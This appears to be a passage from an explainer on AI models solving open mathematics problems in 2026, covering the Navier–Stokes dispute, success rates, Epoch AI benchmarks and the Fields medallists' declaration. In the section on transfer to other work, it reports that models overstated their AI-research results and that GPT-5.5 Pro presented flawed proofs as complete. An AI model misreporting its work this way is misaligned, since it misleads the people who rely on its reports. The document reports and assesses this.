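No solution to the problem existed for the model to memorise, but the method was not entirely new. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a flow that breaks down. Each layer needed a smooth force, but the combined force was too irregular to meet the terms of the prize, so the remaining step was to keep it smooth.

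Others were working on the same step. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several related problems, including a version of the Euler problem. He said they had used AI models, including some of OpenAI's. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that its model had solved the Euler problem with a totally different method. The Navier–Stokes proof did use a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

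OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. In its announcement, it said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Live Science and KDnuggets reported that OpenAI has since said that nothing Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could have influenced the model. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that using unsolved problems does not entirely remove the worry about contamination, because a lab's model might have learned from its customers' unpublished work.

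The rumour alone may have helped, because a lab that hears that rivals have solved a famous problem has good reason to think it can solve the problem too, and to spend millions of dollars trying.

### How many problems did the model fail to solve?

The ten results of August 2026 came without a count of the problems OpenAI had tried. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown wrote that OpenAI had tried "other major problems without success", without saying how many, and that it had not spent much on each. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the team had tried about 500.

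If OpenAI gave the model 20 problems and it solved ten, its success rate was 50%, but if OpenAI gave it 500, the rate was 2%. The ten proofs would impress mathematicians equally in either case, but a researcher deciding whether to give the model a problem would want to know the success rate.

OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 sets of related results, and said that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). If each set answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%. The true rate of complete solutions is probably lower, because some results only make progress on a problem and OpenAI warned that some might contain errors. Many results come with Lean proofs, which almost rule out logical errors.

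The work behind these results was very different from the Navier–Stokes effort. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, which makes them better evidence of what the model can do by itself. No one moved the model to a more promising problem or gave it another group's best ideas, so it probably made any plan that a proof needed.

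The average result took as much computation as about three hours of "thinking" in ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's service for demanding users. This figure excludes failed attempts. If those also took three hours each, the 4,000 attempts took 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours per set of results, which is still remarkably little for research mathematics.

OpenAI again said almost nothing about the model's training, and outsiders don't know how it chose the 4,000 problems. The 9% figure would be much less impressive if the problems were neglected rather than famous. OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, which are helpful, but the lab chose them and they can't show how the model found the other results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's estimate that mathematicians would need months to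 work out whether the proofs contain important new ideas or mostly combine known techniques.

### Choosing the problems beforehand

eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* called the number of attempts "the missing number" in August, and proposed a set of open problems, chosen in advance, on which every failure would count. Epoch AI has built two benchmarks along these lines.

FrontierMath: Open Problems is separate from the original FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid for. It consists of research problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians, including an editorial board, helped to sort the problems into tiers by significance. Each problem's importance is therefore judged before a model solves it, so nobody can adjust that judgement to make the model's result look better.

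Epoch AI retires a problem from the benchmark when an AI solves it, because a later model's solution would no longer be a discovery. It also removes a problem if a person solves it, which happened once while it was still compiling the list. For this reason, it doesn't give each model a percentage score. The list can show what AI has achieved and which system got there first, but it is poorly suited to comparing two models, since the second never gets a fair attempt at the problems the first has solved.

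A failure is also hard to interpret, because some of the problems probably have no solution that the benchmark could recognise. Suppose a problem asks for a network with certain properties. A program can check any network a model proposes, but if no such network exists, even a perfect mathematician would fail. But every problem on the AIME has an answer, so every failure there counts against the model.

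The second benchmark uses problems posed by Erdős, who left many hundreds of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began cataloguing them on a website in 2023, and they became a popular but informal measure of progress. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says the new benchmark aims to make such comparisons more rigorous. This is useful because "solved an Erdős problem" can refer to a famous conjecture or a question hardly anyone had looked at.

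Fixed lists of problems prevent a lab from choosing its problems after seeing the results. They do less to expose unreported failures, because outsiders can see that a listed problem remains unsolved but not whether a lab has privately spent a million dollars trying to solve it.

Epoch AI also hopes to learn how models solve problems. By its account, AI had so far made progress by using existing ideas, often in creative and unexpected ways. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, for example, applied deep results from another branch of number theory to combinatorics. Epoch AI hopes that many of its problems are hard enough to require new techniques. But an expert has to read the proof to judge whether a technique is new, and two experts may well disagree.

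### From mathematics to other work

If research mathematics mainly requires general reasoning ability, models that are good at it should also be good at other difficult work. Two results from autumn 2026 partly test this, though neither involved the internal model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

The first comes from AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one people had recently developed. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method. They ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would have raised it to 43 and Claude Fable 5's to 40.4.

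Claude Fable 5 had solved 88% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. If that score reflected general research ability, the model should have achieved far more than 2% on Epoch AI's task. Two newer models did better on the task but didn't fully solve it. They also already had information about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

One likely reason for the gap is that a mathematician can check an idea by reasoning about it, while a new training method must be tested in slow, expensive experiments. Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. In First Proof, GPT-5.5 Pro similarly presented flawed proofs as complete. Lean or a referee can catch such claims in mathematics, but much other work has no equally reliable check.

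The second result comes from paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 gives these scores:

| Model | Projects done at least as well as by a professional |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
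| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |

GPT-6 Astra makes the most useful comparison, because it had solved ten long-standing open problems before its release. It still fell short of a professional on nearly four freelance projects out of five, did no better than Claude Opus 5.5, and scored about half as much as Claude Fable 5.2. (Anthropic makes the leading model and published the comparison, so some caution is in order.)

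Models also became much better at freelance work in the same year that they improved at research mathematics. The best agent scored only 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They agreed that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they objected that AI companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

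For centuries, a solved problem was good evidence of new understanding, because a person had to understand the problem deeply to solve it and could then explain the solution to others. An AI can produce a correct proof without giving anyone that understanding. This argument is about mathematics rather than AI, but it is an argument about construct validity. Buckmaster called the first proof that Alpöge sent him from a language model "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine, although a computer had verified their result. In First Proof, a referee said that GPT-5.5 Pro's essentially flawless proof about lattices followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

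The labs do not seem to have issued a joint reply, but Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gave a personal one in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept proofs that rely on computers, and the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. In his view, an AI's proof may take many mathematicians to interpret, and that is not necessarily a fault.

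Nguyen's examples show that mathematicians can accept proofs that no individual fully understands. But the examples don't fully answer the medallists' point, because people built the classification over decades and learned a great deal while doing so. When an AI delivers 372 sets of results at once, mathematicians have to do all of that learning afterwards.

OpenAI responded mostly with practical steps. For the October release, it consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It also promised clearer papers, better citations and money for workshops on understanding major AI results. The group welcomed the publication as a first step but warned that mathematical research "cannot consist only of understanding results produced by AI labs", The Express Tribune reports.

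OpenAI and the medallists largely agree on the facts about the use of famous problems as a benchmark. OpenAI wrote in September that it released the Navier–Stokes proof to report on its models' progress and did not intend to claim the prize.
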